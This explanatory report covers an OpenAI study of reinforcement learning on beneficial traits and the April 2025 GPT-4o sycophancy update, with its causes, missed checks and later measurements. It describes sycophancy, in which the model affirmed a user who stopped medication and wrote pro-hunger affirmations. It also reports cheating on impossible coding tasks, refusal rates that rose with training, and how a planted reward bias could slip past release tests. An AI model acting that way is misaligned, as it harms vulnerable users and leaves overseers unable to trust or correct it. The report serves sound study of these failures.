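If bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads, good behaviour might too. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that call for them, covering 12 fields. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and the assistant is rewarded for withdrawing the claim.

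These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard run of reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses.

In a narrower version, the 5% contained only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the finding initially surprised them, and compare it with the earlier discovery that training on bad health advice makes a model broadly malicious. However, the model's score on the standard questions about emergent misalignment rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, which could be chance.

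The researchers also trained a model on the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, so the benefit came from what the graders rewarded. Rewarding helpfulness alone therefore won't give a helpful-only model honesty or care, even in conversations designed to bring them out.

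Some of the trait-trained model's improvement came from refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Finally, they fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice to see whether its good behaviour would last. The figures below are changes in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

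| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| General alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following the Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as intended, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects in the trait-trained model.

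Jagadeesh and colleagues point out an important weakness in the comparison. The other model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so any long run of it might have given the same protection, with or without the traits. A fairer test would put the standard model from the earlier experiments through the same bad medical training.

The protection would be most valuable for open-weight models. But training on bad medical advice is different from deliberately removing a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model could well stay honest and polite after its refusals are removed and still answer every dangerous question. The researchers also warn that if training can entrench a good persona, it can entrench a bad one too.

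## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a post-training error that reached users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update was meant to improve the model's personality but accidentally made it sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, even when this was false or bad for them. This fault was milder than those of the misaligned versions of GPT-4o that researchers trained that year, but unlike them, it reached the public. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

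### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once, and by Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

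Some of the flattery was silly. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers could have hurt somebody. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports, including one from a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. In a Bloomberg reporter's example, a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

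Refusal training offers little protection against most of this, because the harm comes from bad answers to acceptable questions. For example, a person who asks for an opinion on a business plan has not made a harmful request, so there is nothing to refuse.

### How the reward changed

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The training was the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards measured whether an answer was correct, safe or in line with the Model Spec, and others measured whether users liked it.

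The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

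A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on the cereal café, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The main reward is 0.80 for the candid answer and 0.60 for the flattering one. A new reward based on user feedback gives them 0.50 and 0.90, and a second new reward, perhaps for using what ChatGPT remembers about the user, gives them 0.50 and 0.80. Each new reward is multiplied by 0.4 before it is added to the main reward.

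| Rewards used in training | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward alone | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Main reward and user feedback | **1.00** | 0.96 |
| Main reward and memory | **1.00** | 0.92 |
| All three | 1.20 | **1.28** |

A team that added each new reward to the main one separately would see the candid answer score higher both times. In the last row, the main reward still scores the candid answer 0.20 higher, but the two new rewards score the flattering answer higher by 0.16 and 0.12, a total of 0.28. Training then favours flattery in every conversation where the scores follow this pattern.

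The real changes may have interacted differently. OpenAI said only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, not that memory had its own reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to putting too much weight on conversations that users had liked.

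### Why the checks did not stop it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had already instructed its models to avoid it in the Model Spec, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

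OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else's. The version OpenAI later released, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence for the update than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data, which was also one of the things the tests measured. A model rewarded for approval will probably get more approval in a trial whether or not its advice has improved. A short trial also can't show much about what happens to people who follow bad advice for months.

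Expert testers noticed the problem during what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which they talk to each new model before release. Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal finding.

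OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts because the metrics were good and users in the trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Georgetown Law points to other possible causes, such as departures from OpenAI's safety teams and less time for safety testing. These factors may have contributed, but more testers would not necessarily have changed the outcome, since OpenAI went ahead even though the existing testers had noticed that something seemed off.

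### What OpenAI promised

The two accounts contain a long list of changes. The main ones were:

- to treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B results look good
- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its other automated tests and user trials
- to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback in training
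- to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else
- to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations
- to let users choose among several personalities

The first promise is the most important because it addresses the decision that let the update through. It is also the hardest to check. Outsiders can see whether a company publishes a sycophancy score, but they would rarely hear about a launch it cancelled because a tester had a bad feeling.

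According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, called GG, that was also sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. GG remained the default, with a revised system prompt.

The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, which began in March and continued through the summer. The investigation can't establish how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT, but it suggests that the less conspicuous sycophancy of the versions before and after HH mattered more than HH itself.

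### OpenAI's later measurements

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for GPT-5. It built a grader that scored how sycophantic each answer was and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster version of GPT-5 0.052 and GPT-5 Thinking 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophantic answers from the faster version were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

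OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o in use that summer, so the improvement over HH was probably larger. However, the reported measure was a sycophancy score, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on such a score. The April A/B test had the same weakness, though a grader that looks for flattery is much more reliable than a user who has just been flattered. The results from real conversations are more convincing than those from the fixed prompts.

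*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport, and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The company then made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". It said in its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. By then OpenAI was evidently running such tests on small updates too. It had reason to, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cited in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026).

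OpenAI has since published less about sycophancy. When it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026, a research lead said the new version was less sycophantic but gave no figure, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. The August 2026 system card for ChatGPT's new default models has no section on sycophancy, though it covers related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

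In that card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, with 90.1% of its replies acceptable compared with 96.7%. OpenAI released the model after a trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a user trial than to a warning, but this trial counted bad responses instead of relying on what users liked.

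### Independent measurements

Outside researchers have found less progress than OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 would suggest. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 models in a study published in Science in March 2026 and summarised in Lee's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026). They used about 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and most commenters judged that they had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again, so thumbs-up data would reward sycophantic answers.

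Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 102 models, including GPT-5.6, from 17 companies. In each message, a user described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024.

Conlon and Schwardmann's other results are more encouraging. In their experiment with 1,500 people, talking to an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together, because even slanted advice contained useful information. Nearly all of this benefit disappeared when the chatbot was told to be more sycophantic. Users also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict OpenAI's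 A/B test. But the experiment gave participants specific decisions to make, whereas ChatGPT's users often talk about themselves. HH may also have won the A/B test partly because of its other improvements.

Whether a model's sycophancy appears to be fixed can depend on how a tester words the question. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on everyday choices such as a cat's name. Older models tended to agree a little more when a user wrote that one name "is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally. Newer ones agreed less, by 28 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna. But when the user first said that they had settled on the name and then asked if it was the better choice, the same model agreed 48 points more. A plainly stated preference raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models.

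Parikh warns that if developers trained their models on leading questions of this kind, the models would pass a fixed test but still give way to users who phrased things differently. Parikh also tested the open Olmo 3.1 model at different stages of training. The effect of a stated preference rose from 19 points to 42 during preference tuning, so ordinary post-training can increase sycophancy without thumbs-up data from customers.

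Results for other companies also vary. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in the second generation to 1.83 in version 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in the third generation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than Opus 5's 1.77. The Russian magazine TechInsider reports that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over several years and found that almost half had disappeared, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

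GPT-5 was therefore probably a real improvement on GPT-4o, but there is little sign that the industry as a whole has solved the problem.

### What outsiders could have found out

Users could discover for themselves that ChatGPT had become sycophantic by comparing its answers with those of the previous week, and they could post the worst ones. The cause was much harder to find. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the system prompt as a possible cause. An OpenAI model designer had also said publicly that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison, who had published the prompt change, described it as a temporary fix after he read OpenAI's second account.

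It was natural to suspect the system prompt, because users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt but not the rewards used to train it. Without OpenAI's account, outsiders could have guessed that user feedback was involved, since researchers already knew that people often prefer flattering answers. But they could not have learned that the company had just added a reward based on that feedback, that the A/B test had gone well, or that expert testers had doubts. OpenAI normally keeps such details confidential and published these only after a public embarrassment.

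Even so, OpenAI left out a lot. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had approved the update, what score a model needed for release, and how OpenAI had tested its fixes. The public learned about the Slack channel and the restored version's sycophancy because employees talked to journalists.

### Accidents and sabotage

Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, but the case shows how much a person with access to the training rewards could change. Several well-meant adjustments that had each passed their own test altered how the chatbot treated hundreds of millions of people, and the release process did not stop the update.

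Someone planting a bias deliberately would know which tests the model had to pass and could choose a change that none of them measured. HH was so sycophantic that users noticed within a day, but GG's milder sycophancy lasted much longer.

If somebody did notice, the culprit could plausibly call it a mistake, because a badly weighted reward looks the same whatever the motive. Telling a deliberate change from a mistake would require records of who proposed each change, what reason they gave and what the tests showed before approval. OpenAI could evidently reconstruct much of this, since its teams found the likely cause within days of starting to look. But that investigation began with complaints from users, and a model that quietly favoured somebody might never draw complaints.
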